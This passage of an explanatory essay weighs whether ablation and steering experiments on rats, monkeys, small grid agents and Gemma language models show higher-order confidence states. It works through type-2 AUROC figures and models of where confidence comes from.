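Another reply to the sceptics is Kepecs and Mainen's view that confidence can be both higher order and simple. In their model, according to *Metacognition*, confidence is just the evidence in favour of one option over the other. They are right that a state about a decision could be as simple as a state about a temperature. This answers the objection that rats aren't clever enough to have higher-order states, but it gives no reason to think that the signal is about the decision rather than the dots or the odour.

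A weaker standard for higher-order states would make step 4 true. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* holds that awareness arises when a system has information about its own internal states, which takes a circuit that monitors activity in a particular subsystem. The second wire comes close to meeting this standard, but so do many other connections, because most neurons receive their input from other neurons. The conclusion would then be much less interesting, because a higher-order state would no longer distinguish an animal that registers its own uncertainty from one that is merely uncertain.

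### Why higher-order theory expects separability

The philosopher David Rosenthal and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau start with higher-order theory and ask what we should expect if it is true. If seeing a bus consciously requires a separate representation of oneself as seeing it, a person should be able to lose that representation and still act on what she saw. The theory therefore predicts cases in which awareness changes but performance doesn't.

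A successful prediction supports a theory only to the extent that the outcome was less likely under rival theories. Suppose that under higher-order theory there is a 90% chance of finding an area whose silencing impairs only the bets. First-order theories allow for second pathways, relays and noisy connections, so the chance under them might be 80%. The finding would then favour higher-order theory by a ratio of 9 to 8, which should hardly change anyone's mind. These numbers are made up, but it is hard to think of a reason why the finding would be unlikely under first-order theories.

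Failing to find a dissociation would be equally inconclusive. Singh and colleagues treat separability as a practical sign of a state about another state, but leave it out of the definition because some accounts of introspection do not specify whether the two mechanisms are separable. One population of neurons might carry both the decision and a representation of it. Any drug that disrupted one would then disrupt the other.

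### Models of where confidence comes from

More detailed behavioural data can at least narrow down the architecture. Maniscalco and Lau (2016) compared three families of models. In single-channel models, the choice and the confidence rating use the same evidence. In dual-channel models, they use separate streams of evidence. In hierarchical models, a later stage evaluates the evidence that produced the choice and adds its own noise. Fleming and Daw also consider a postdecisional model, in which new evidence arrives after the choice.

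The device with two wires is a single-channel model. The table shows the effect of changing the source of its confidence. All the additional noise and evidence has a standard deviation of 1, and the device makes the best possible use of the evidence. Accuracy is 84% throughout.

| Model | Source of confidence | Type-2 AUROC | Can confidence fall below 0.5? | Does the choice itself add information? |
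|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-channel | *x* | 0.80 | No | No |
| Hierarchical | *x* with extra noise | 0.67 | No | Yes |
| Postdecisional | *x* plus a later sample | 0.95 | Yes | No |
| Dual-channel | A separate sample | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |

A type-2 AUROC above 0.80 would exclude the first two models, because in both the bet is based only on evidence that was also available for the choice. A lower value is less informative, because a dual-channel device whose second sample had a standard deviation of 3 would score 0.68, almost the same as the hierarchical device.

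Error detection, in which confidence falls below 0.5, helps more. A hierarchical device that correctly allows for the noise in its wire can't detect its own errors. Every value of *x* that makes it choose right is evidence for right, so its confidence in that choice should never fall below 0.5, however noisy its copy of *x*. The postdecisional and dual-channel devices can detect their errors, because they may receive evidence that contradicts the choice.

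These two differ in the remaining column. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the chooser treats its own choice as evidence. Suppose the dual-channel device has chosen rightward motion. Given its known accuracy of 84%, the choice alone multiplies the odds of rightward motion by 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3.

| Second sample | Probability of rightward motion, ignoring the choice | Probability after taking the choice into account |
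|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

If the postdecisional device has perfect memory, its choice adds no information, because its total already includes the evidence that led to the choice. If it loses some of that evidence, the choice becomes informative again as a record of what was lost.

Fleming and Daw therefore predict that confidence ratings should separate right answers from wrong ones better when people give them after choosing. They found support in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Ratings tracked accuracy better when people decided before rating. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports the same advantage in two further experiments. The model also predicts lower confidence overall after a choice, but the drop wasn't significant in the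 anagram experiment and appeared in only one of the other two.

In another experiment that Fleming and Daw describe, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Pulses that favoured the movement a person had made raised their confidence in correct choices, and pulses that favoured the other movement lowered it. Confidence again changed without a change in accuracy, but this time the most direct explanation is that the pulses altered information about a movement.

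These results suggest that people's confidence often uses more than the evidence behind the choice, but they don't show which architecture is right. Maniscalco and Lau's hierarchical models gave the best account of people's visibility ratings in their own masking experiment. In *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence*, the best model instead combined the evidence for the choice with a separate estimate of stimulus strength. It outperformed a model with noisy evidence, a two-channel model and a postdecisional model.

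The models also make silencing experiments harder to interpret. In the second-order model, metacognitive sensitivity falls if the confidence sample becomes either noisier or more correlated with the decision sample. If the dual-channel device's two samples became identical, its AUROC would drop from 0.92 to 0.80, although each sample would be as precise as before. A drug could therefore make bets less informative by making the confidence sample less independent of the decision sample, without destroying any estimate of confidence. Some mismatches between confidence and accuracy can also arise without a second system. People tend to be overconfident about hard decisions and underconfident about easy ones, and the single Bayesian model of Khalvati and colleagues reproduces this tendency.

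The second-order model comes closest to what step 4 requires. Its equations include a hidden variable for the state of the decision system, and the chooser infers that variable from its own action. But a chooser described by the model need not represent its own mental state. In the example, the whole inference amounts to adding a constant to the log odds of the option it chose. A rat could learn to do that without representing a decider, just as a person can trust a bathroom scale that is usually right without knowing how it works. Fleming and Daw say that their model describes the computation and not the mechanism, so we can't use it to determine whether the brain represents a decider or only adds the constant.

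### Confidence in a choice and awareness of a stimulus

Even if a rat's confidence were about its decision, it wouldn't follow that silencing it changed what the rat was aware of. Confidence in a choice and awareness of a stimulus can come apart in both directions:

| | Confident in the choice | Unsure of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of the stimulus | Reading a bus number up close | Seeing dots clearly but not which way they drift |
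| Not aware of the stimulus | Blindsight with a hunch | Blindsight that feels like guessing |

*Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* proposes that the brain could have one state for whether anything is there and separate states for what the thing is. Being unaware of a circle would then be much like being unaware of a square, even though seeing a circle is quite different from seeing a square. A person could be 99% sure that she saw a shape but only 55% sure that it was a circle, and a bet on "circle" would measure the second figure.

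Blindsight is the obvious test case, since people who have it deny seeing the stimuli that they discriminate. Higher-order theory can naturally explain this by saying that the first-order state survives and guides the choice, but the person no longer represents herself as seeing. But the damage is to the visual cortex, so it also removes much of the ordinary first-order processing. A first-order theorist can say that the remaining processing is enough for a correct guess but too weak, or of the wrong kind, for an experience.

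A better comparison would hold performance constant in people with undamaged brains. Maniscalco and Lau did this with masking, using displays that people identified equally well but rated as differently visible. This removes the gross difference that damage causes, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal first-order states. In the device, means of ±2 with a standard deviation of 2 give the same 84% accuracy as means of ±1 with a standard deviation of 1. The values of *x* are twice as large in the first case, so people who rated visibility by the size of *x* would rate that display as clearer without any change at a higher level.

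Some people with blindsight develop a hunch that their answer was right but still report no visual experience. Fleming and Daw suggest that these people may be using their own response as evidence. Someone who has learned that her guesses are right 84% of the time can be 84% confident in each one. Her confidence would be high and well calibrated on average, but it would be the same for right and wrong answers, giving a type-2 AUROC of 0.5. If her hunches did separate right answers from wrong ones, she would have metacognitive sensitivity but still no awareness of the stimulus.

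Researchers still disagree about whether dissociations between confidence and visibility are evidence against higher-order theory. Some think they are, because the theory ties conscious experience closely to metacognition. Its defenders reply that the theory allows such dissociations. Their reply is reasonable, since representing oneself as seeing a bus is different from judging that one has read its number correctly. But it also makes animal experiments weaker evidence for the theory. If confidence can change without awareness changing, a rat whose waiting times no longer follow its accuracy may be smelling the odours exactly as before.

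### What would make a signal about the animal's own state

Singh and colleagues suggest some properties that would make it more plausible that a signal is about the system's own processing. They regard them as evidence and not as proof. They also require privileged access, meaning that the signal must depend on something in the system that an observer couldn't recover from the input alone. Their conditions carry over to animals without much change:

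| Condition | How to test it in animals | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Repeat exactly the same stimulus | Monkeys' bets followed their accuracy even for identical sequences of dots |
| Suitable generality | Vary the source of the uncertainty | Some rat neurons signalled confidence about both smells and sounds |
| Use as information about the animal's own processing | Check whether the signal guides several kinds of behaviour | The same neurons predicted waits and changes in later choices |
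| Difference between the content and the cue | Change how reliable the evidence is without changing its size | No clear test |

The device passes the test for privileged access because *x* varies while the motion of the dots stays the same. The test excludes simple rules about the stimulus but can't exclude the second wire. Generality and varied use are harder to achieve with one wire, so the results in rats are some evidence of a higher-order state. However, an expectation of reward could also meet both of these conditions.

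The last condition is stricter. A signal about the reliability of the animal's own evidence should follow that reliability even when the usual cue to it is misleading. In the device, this cue is the size of *x*. With a noise level of 1, a value of 1.5 means that the choice is 95% likely to be correct. If the noise level rises to 2 and nothing else changes, the same value means that the choice is only 68% likely to be correct. The second wire carries 1.5 in both cases, so the device would bet the same amount, whereas a system that represented its own noise would bet less when the noise was higher.

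The extra noise has to come from inside the animal. *Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (Locke, Landy and Mamassian, 2022) distinguishes three ways of computing confidence: from a full probability distribution, from the strength of the evidence, or from cues in the stimulus that usually accompany uncertainty. If the experimenter adds noise by making the picture grainy, an animal could use the third method, betting less because grainy pictures have brought little reward, without representing its own uncertainty.

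Sensitivity to noise doesn't establish a higher-order state either. In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, people rated their sense of having caused an event. The effect of the event's delay on their ratings depended on how noisy their perception of it was. This interaction doesn't show that people were taking account of their own noise, because a model in which they never represented it could produce the same result. Noise changes the signals on which people base their ratings.

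The microstimulation experiments by Fetsch and colleagues come closest to a test in monkeys. The current seems to have added noise inside the visual cortex, yet it made the monkeys slightly more confident when the evidence was most evenly balanced. We would expect this if confidence were just a second readout of the sensory signals, but also if the monkeys represented their own reliability and got it wrong.

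Practice could help distinguish these possibilities. If the monkeys had many sessions with stimulation that added noise, and bet less as they learned how unreliable it made them, they would no longer be going by the size of the evidence alone, but they might have learned only that trials with a certain odd pattern of activity earn little reward. A stronger test would then add internal noise in a different way, perhaps by stimulating another area, and look at the first few bets, before any rewards had taught the monkeys to bet less. They should already bet less if they can assess the reliability of their own evidence, but not if they have only learned about one pattern of activity.

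## Ablating the part of an AI system that signals uncertainty

A researcher who silences part of a rat's brain with a drug can't be sure exactly which circuits the drug reached. In an artificial network, where the connections are specified in code, a researcher can remove one component and leave the rest unchanged. This is called ablation, and it usually means setting the component's output to zero or to its average value. An obvious target is an uncertainty head, a separate output that estimates whether the network's answer is right.

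The idea of adding a separate confidence output dates to at least 2010, when Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans paired a network that performed a task with another that monitored it and learned to wager on its answers. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues trained a network to classify images and gave it a separate output that estimated the probability that it was correct. The network reproduced several mismatches between confidence and accuracy seen in people, but its choices and confidence seemed to depend on a common decision variable, so a network with a separate confidence output may still base its confidence on the same evidence as its choices.

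### An agent with a removable self-model

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, ran an ablation motivated by higher-order theory. The subjects were small artificial agents that move around a grid and see a 7-by-7 patch of it. One of two cue types appears briefly, partly obscured by noise, and the agent reports which it was by moving to one of two zones. On half the trials, it also gives a confidence between 0 and 1. Confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins a point if the report was correct and loses one if it was wrong. Lower confidence counts as opting out and scores nothing.

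The agent's workspace holds information about the cue in four memory slots. A policy reads the workspace and chooses actions. A self-model compresses 89 numbers that describe the agent's internal state, and a confidence head reads the self-model to produce the agent's confidence.

Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points, then tested each with its self-model working and with the self-model's output set to zero.

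| | Self-model intact | Self-model zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 88.2% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Confidence | Higher when correct | Stuck near 0.54 |

Phua compares the result to blindsight, because the agents could still do the task but their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. The result also looks like a cleaner version of muscimol's effect on the rats' waiting times.

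### Why the result was built in

The agent's design guaranteed both halves of this result. The policy didn't depend on the self-model, so zeroing the self-model couldn't change what the agent did. Phua chose this design so that accuracy would be preserved. In a different experiment, Phua used agents whose policies did depend on the self-model. The difference of 0.3 percentage points is probably variation between test episodes.

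The confidence head, by contrast, received input only from the self-model. With that input set to zero, it had to report the same confidence on every trial, which gives a type-2 AUROC of exactly 0.5.

The AUROC was high before the ablation largely because Phua trained the confidence head directly on whether the agent's intended report was correct. The self-model may also have had little to compute, because its 89 inputs included the policy's scores for the seven possible actions and two measures of uncertainty. If only two actions are in contention, the policy gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 88% when their scores differ by 2, and 62% when they differ by 0.5. The self-model could have done well by passing this difference on to the confidence head. After training, the self-model's output varied along only about two dimensions, which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't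 establish it.

Even the value of 0.54 depends on the method of ablation. If a head has learned to predict correctness, its average confidence should be close to the agent's accuracy, about 0.88. Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros, an unusual input that seems to have pushed confidence well below that. Substituting the self-model's average output instead might have fixed confidence at a higher value, with the same AUROC of 0.5. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex left the rats' average wait unchanged, so the agents probably differed from the rats in this respect.

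### The controls and the missing half

In Phua's controls, replacing the self-model's output with noise or a scrambled version of itself also reduced the AUROC to about 0.5, so the confidence head needed the right information, not just any input. The self-model also predicted correctness slightly better than a summary made by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most, so training had selected information relevant to being correct. A further control would give the confidence head only the seven action scores and the two measures of uncertainty. If it did as well with those nine numbers, the rest of the self-model's input would be unnecessary.

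In another control, Phua left the self-model intact but removed the workspace. The agent's confidence became uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.49. It also opted out on 14% of trials instead of 4%, so removing the workspace did not make it confident about everything.

The main result is a single dissociation, although Phua calls it a double one. No ablation made the agents less accurate while leaving their metacognitive sensitivity intact. Removing the workspace doesn't count, since it made their confidence uninformative.

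Another of Phua's experiments shows that ablating a component can fail to reveal what it contributed. Agents without a self-model fell to 75% accuracy when Phua added workspace noise equal to about 4% of the signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80% even with noise at 50% of the signal, and they remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off and had the policy read the workspace directly. Their robustness may have come from the way they were trained, and someone who only ablated the self-model afterwards would have concluded that it did not contribute to it.

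Phua states that the agents are not conscious and describes them as reference implementations of the theories. The agent is more complex than the two-wire device, but it stayed accurate for the same reason.

### A confidence signal after the answer

Developers don't build a separate confidence module into ordinary language models, so any separation between a model's confidence and its answers must have arisen in training. Three papers from 2026, all led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind, describe interventions on models' confidence signals.

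A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, and updates them through a series of layers. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can treat the probability of the model's answer as a measure of its confidence, or ask the model to state how confident it is.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for the source of stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it trivia questions with the answers it had produced earlier, then asked it to rate its confidence. The important activity occurred at the line break just after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so this activity could not depend on the request for a rating, which came later.

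| Intervention at the line break | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Add activity typical of high or low confidence | Rises or falls accordingly |
| Blank out the answer, then restore normal activity at the line break | Drops to the lowest level, then partly recovers |
| Replace the activity with its average | Partly disrupted |
| Insert the activity from a question with a different confidence rating | Moves towards that question's rating |
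| Stop the model from consulting the line break when it writes its rating | Up to 21% of ratings change, against about 10% in a control |

The same interventions one token later had almost no effect. The swap left the question and answer unchanged, so only the inserted activity could have moved the rating. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. The model's rating therefore reflects more than how probable its answer was.

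Ablating the line break, the closest match to muscimol, had only a partial effect, so the line break probably isn't the only route for information about confidence. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, this information was spread through the reasoning, which masked the ablation's effect.

None of these interventions could have changed the answer, because it was already in the text and later activity can't affect earlier tokens. As with Phua's agents, the unchanged answer is therefore not evidence of how the model is organised. The researchers also mainly measured how far the ratings moved. To match the rat experiment, they would need to show that the ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

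### Steering a model towards abstaining

A model's stated confidence might have no influence on what it does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence signals by giving models factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain if none seemed clearly correct.

The researchers recorded Gemma 3 27B's activations on questions it had answered correctly. They took 25 on which its best answer was far more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the two probabilities were much closer. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a direction, which they used to steer the model by adding it to or subtracting it from the activations on 500 new questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions.

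| | Strongest low-confidence steering | Strongest high-confidence steering |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

The last two rows follow from the first two if the model gave the same answers to the questions it attempted in both conditions. On that assumption, high-confidence steering made the model answer an additional 59.5% of the questions. About 51% of these extra answers were correct, compared with 59% of the answers it gave when steered towards caution. The cautious model was therefore slightly better than random at choosing which questions to skip.

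Steering changed how readily the model answered, much as silencing the pulvinar changed how often monkeys took the escape option. It didn't reduce metacognitive sensitivity, which would have made the model abstain on the wrong questions. The figures can't show whether steering changed individual answers, because the model attempted different sets of questions in the two conditions.

The experiment is also partly circular. The researchers defined the direction partly by the probability of abstaining, so it isn't surprising that moving along it changed how often the model abstained. They tried to separate changes in confidence from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a choice, and attributed 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to the rule. But they measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, which is close to the behaviour it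 was meant to explain.

Other evidence from the study doesn't have this problem. The researchers measured each model's confidence before giving it the option to abstain, and in all four models this confidence predicted which questions the model later declined. Stated confidence improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the answer's probability, although it predicted whether the answer was correct less well than that probability did. Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with a second-order signal in Fleming and Daw's sense, but say that it doesn't establish one.

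### Confidence in being right, or readiness to commit

A signal that influences abstention but predicts accuracy poorly may not be an estimate of accuracy. Kumaran (2026) investigated this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using a task modelled on the rats' choice between waiting and leaving. An LLM answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

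For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for whether the answer was correct (the type-2 AUROC) and another for whether the model later committed to it. Across eight models and several sets of questions, stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16. The answer's probability predicted both about equally well.

A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence matched accuracy perfectly. Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 0.9 confidence and is right on 90% of them, and gives the other half with 0.6 confidence and is right on 60%. If the model commits only when its confidence is above 0.75, confidence predicts commitment perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some confident answers are wrong and many less confident ones are right.

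Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could explain. In the four models that answered without writing out their reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). If it had contained extra evidence about accuracy, it should have predicted correctness too. This is good evidence that stated confidence includes something besides an estimate of accuracy, provided the answer's probability is a good stand-in for the model's evidence.

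Activations in a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, showed a similar pattern. They were recorded just after the model answered, before it was told that it could abstain. From these, a simple classifier could predict whether the model would later commit to its answer (AUROC 0.94) better than whether the answer was correct (0.66). With activations from the end of the question, before the model answered, the scores were 0.68 and 0.53, so the signal wasn't just the difficulty of the question.

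Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along a direction associated with stated confidence, after removing the component it shared with the answer's probability. Pushing the model towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with. The answer was again fixed before the intervention.

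| Intervention | Answers | Confidence | Abstention or bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the self-model in Phua's agents | Protected by the wiring | Frozen near 0.54 | Confidence above 0.5, so the agents should nearly always bet |
| Altering activity at the line break in Gemma 3 | Already in the text | Ratings changed | Not tested |
| Steering Gemma 3 from low to high confidence | Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% to 53.7% | Best answer became more probable | Fell from 66.5% to 7.0% |
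| Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence | Already in the text | Rated before the intervention | Abstained more often |

These experiments show that language models contain activity that can change their stated confidence or their willingness to answer. They haven't yet shown that removing this activity makes confidence less accurate without making the model's answers worse. All three papers come from overlapping teams at one company, and the experiments on model internals mostly used that company's models, so the findings need independent replication.

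### An indicator and a stricter test

In the 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and suggested that an AI system with more of them is a better candidate for being conscious. One indicator, taken from higher-order theory, is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another is that the system uses the results of that monitoring when it forms beliefs and chooses actions.

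Phua's agent arguably has the monitoring indicator, since its confidence was higher when its noisy information about the cue supported a correct report. A confidence signal about trivia fits the indicator's wording less well because it doesn't concern perception. Finding an indicator in a simple agent isn't a serious objection to it, because an indicator only has to raise the probability of consciousness. But if a few lines of code can add this one, it should raise that probability very little on its own.

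Singh and colleagues set a higher standard for introspection: a system must represent its own processing, not merely be sensitive to it. They compare this to the difference between ordinary and reflective computer programs. Every program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeded some threshold, and it would often be right even though it had only detected a large number.

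Singh and colleagues applied this reasoning to an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes noticed that researchers had altered their activations. The models might have detected the intervention itself, or only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues tested four open models and added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. The open models often reported these trials as interventions too, even when instructed to tell the two apart. This suggests that they were detecting only that something was unusual.

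Butlin, Long and colleagues treat monitoring that does the right job as some evidence in itself, but Singh and colleagues want to know how the system does the job, because a simple threshold can produce the same reports as self-representation. Ablation helps only a little with their question. It can show which component the reports depend on, but a program that used only a threshold would also stop reporting if someone deleted the threshold.

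### Three cases

Suppose a company adds an uncertainty head to a finished image classifier and later removes it. The table shows how the further conditions for a higher-order state apply to this head, to Phua's self-model and to the signals in language models.

| Condition | Added uncertainty head | Phua's self-model | Learned signal in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Reads internal activity, but an outsider might predict its output | Same | Same |
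| Generality | One task | One task | Trivia, mathematics and general knowledge |
| Use for several kinds of behaviour | A number for users | One kind of bet | Stated confidence and abstention |
| Follows reliability when the usual cue misleads | No reason to expect it | Not tested | Not tested |

Privileged access is difficult to establish for all three. The monkey test, which repeats an identical stimulus, can't be applied directly because a trained network normally does the same computation each time it gets the same input. Singh and colleagues cite a proposal that a system should have to report on itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They also found that some earlier evidence of introspection failed a similar test. Models had learned to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activations, but simple classifiers that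 saw only the input did just as well.

Kumaran and colleagues point out that supplying an answer to a language model as text produces the same activity as having the model generate it. The signal after the answer would therefore be the same if a person had typed that answer, so it looks more like a judgement that the answer fits the question than a judgement about the model's own decision. A model could still represent every answer in that position as its own, but these experiments don't test whether it does.

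The added uncertainty head is the clearest case. It is the second wire with more parameters, so removing it gives us no reason to think the classifier ever had a higher-order state.

Phua's self-model is a slightly better candidate for higher-order content. It receives only the agent's internal states and intended actions, not the grid itself, and it learned to predict whether the agent's own report would be correct. Some philosophers hold that a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, and on that view the self-model's output might be about the agent's decision. But the same argument would apply to most uncertainty heads, which are also trained to predict whether the network's answer is right. Accepting it would make higher-order content very common, and higher-order theorists would have to explain what else a state needs to make an experience conscious.

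The stricter test of whether confidence follows reliability would be straightforward to run on Phua's agents. Phua already added noise to the workspace in the robustness experiment, but measured only accuracy. A researcher could check whether the agents' confidence fell along with their accuracy at noise levels not used in training. If the noise also made the action scores more similar, that similarity could be a simpler explanation for the drop in confidence, so the best trials would be those on which the scores remained far apart.

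The signals in language models are the best candidates in terms of generality and use. Nobody built them in, they appear across several kinds of question, and they influence both confidence ratings and abstention. But ratings and abstention may not depend on the same signal. Steering Gemma 3 just before it answered changed how often it abstained, while steering at a similar point in the other study had no effect on stated confidence. Models also don't always act on information about their own abilities. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave models their own scores in different subjects, but this didn't significantly reduce how often they went ahead and failed in their weak subjects. An external system that restricted what they could attempt did reduce these failures.

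It is less clear what the learned signals represent. If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit, it may be closer to an intention than to an assessment of the answer. An intention to withhold an answer can guide behaviour without representing any other mental state. So none of the three cases provides good evidence of a higher-order state, and the evidence is weakest in the case with the cleanest dissociation.

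### Where the comparison with animals holds

The comparison between animals and AI systems is strongest for the measurements. Type-2 AUROC means the same thing whether it is calculated from a rat's waits, an agent's confidence or a language model's ratings. It fell in both the rats and Phua's agents while accuracy held steady. Steering a language model also resembles microstimulation in monkeys, because both push activity in a chosen direction and shift the resulting bets or abstentions.

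Spared decisions tell us less in these AI experiments than in the rat experiment. Before Lak and colleagues injected muscimol, the rats' odour choices might have depended on the orbitofrontal cortex, so finding that the choices were unimpaired was a discovery about the brain. In Phua's agents, and in the experiments done after a language model had already answered, the ablation could not have impaired the decision.

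The animal evidence also complicates the comparison. Kumaran notes that studies of people usually don't test whether confidence predicts later behaviour better than it predicts accuracy, and asks whether some biological confidence signals might be control signals that are only loosely related to the truth. In rats, researchers could compare how well orbitofrontal activity predicts waiting with how well it predicts accuracy, if they allowed for the gap that a threshold alone can produce.

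A better artificial counterpart to the rat experiment would start with a network that had learned both to decide and to bet from reward alone, like the one described earlier that learned the sure-target task. Phua considers it an open question whether agents like those in the ablation experiment could learn calibrated confidence this way, without labels for correctness. Nobody would have chosen where such a network represented confidence, so ablating parts of it could show whether the decision and the bet were separable.

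In a language model, the intervention would have to come before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that activity at the last token before Gemma 3 answered explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in its answer's probability. Removing the components that explain this variation could easily damage the answer as well. The result would be much closer to what muscimol did to the rats if the model answered just as accurately and abstained about as often, but no longer on the questions it was likely to get wrong.
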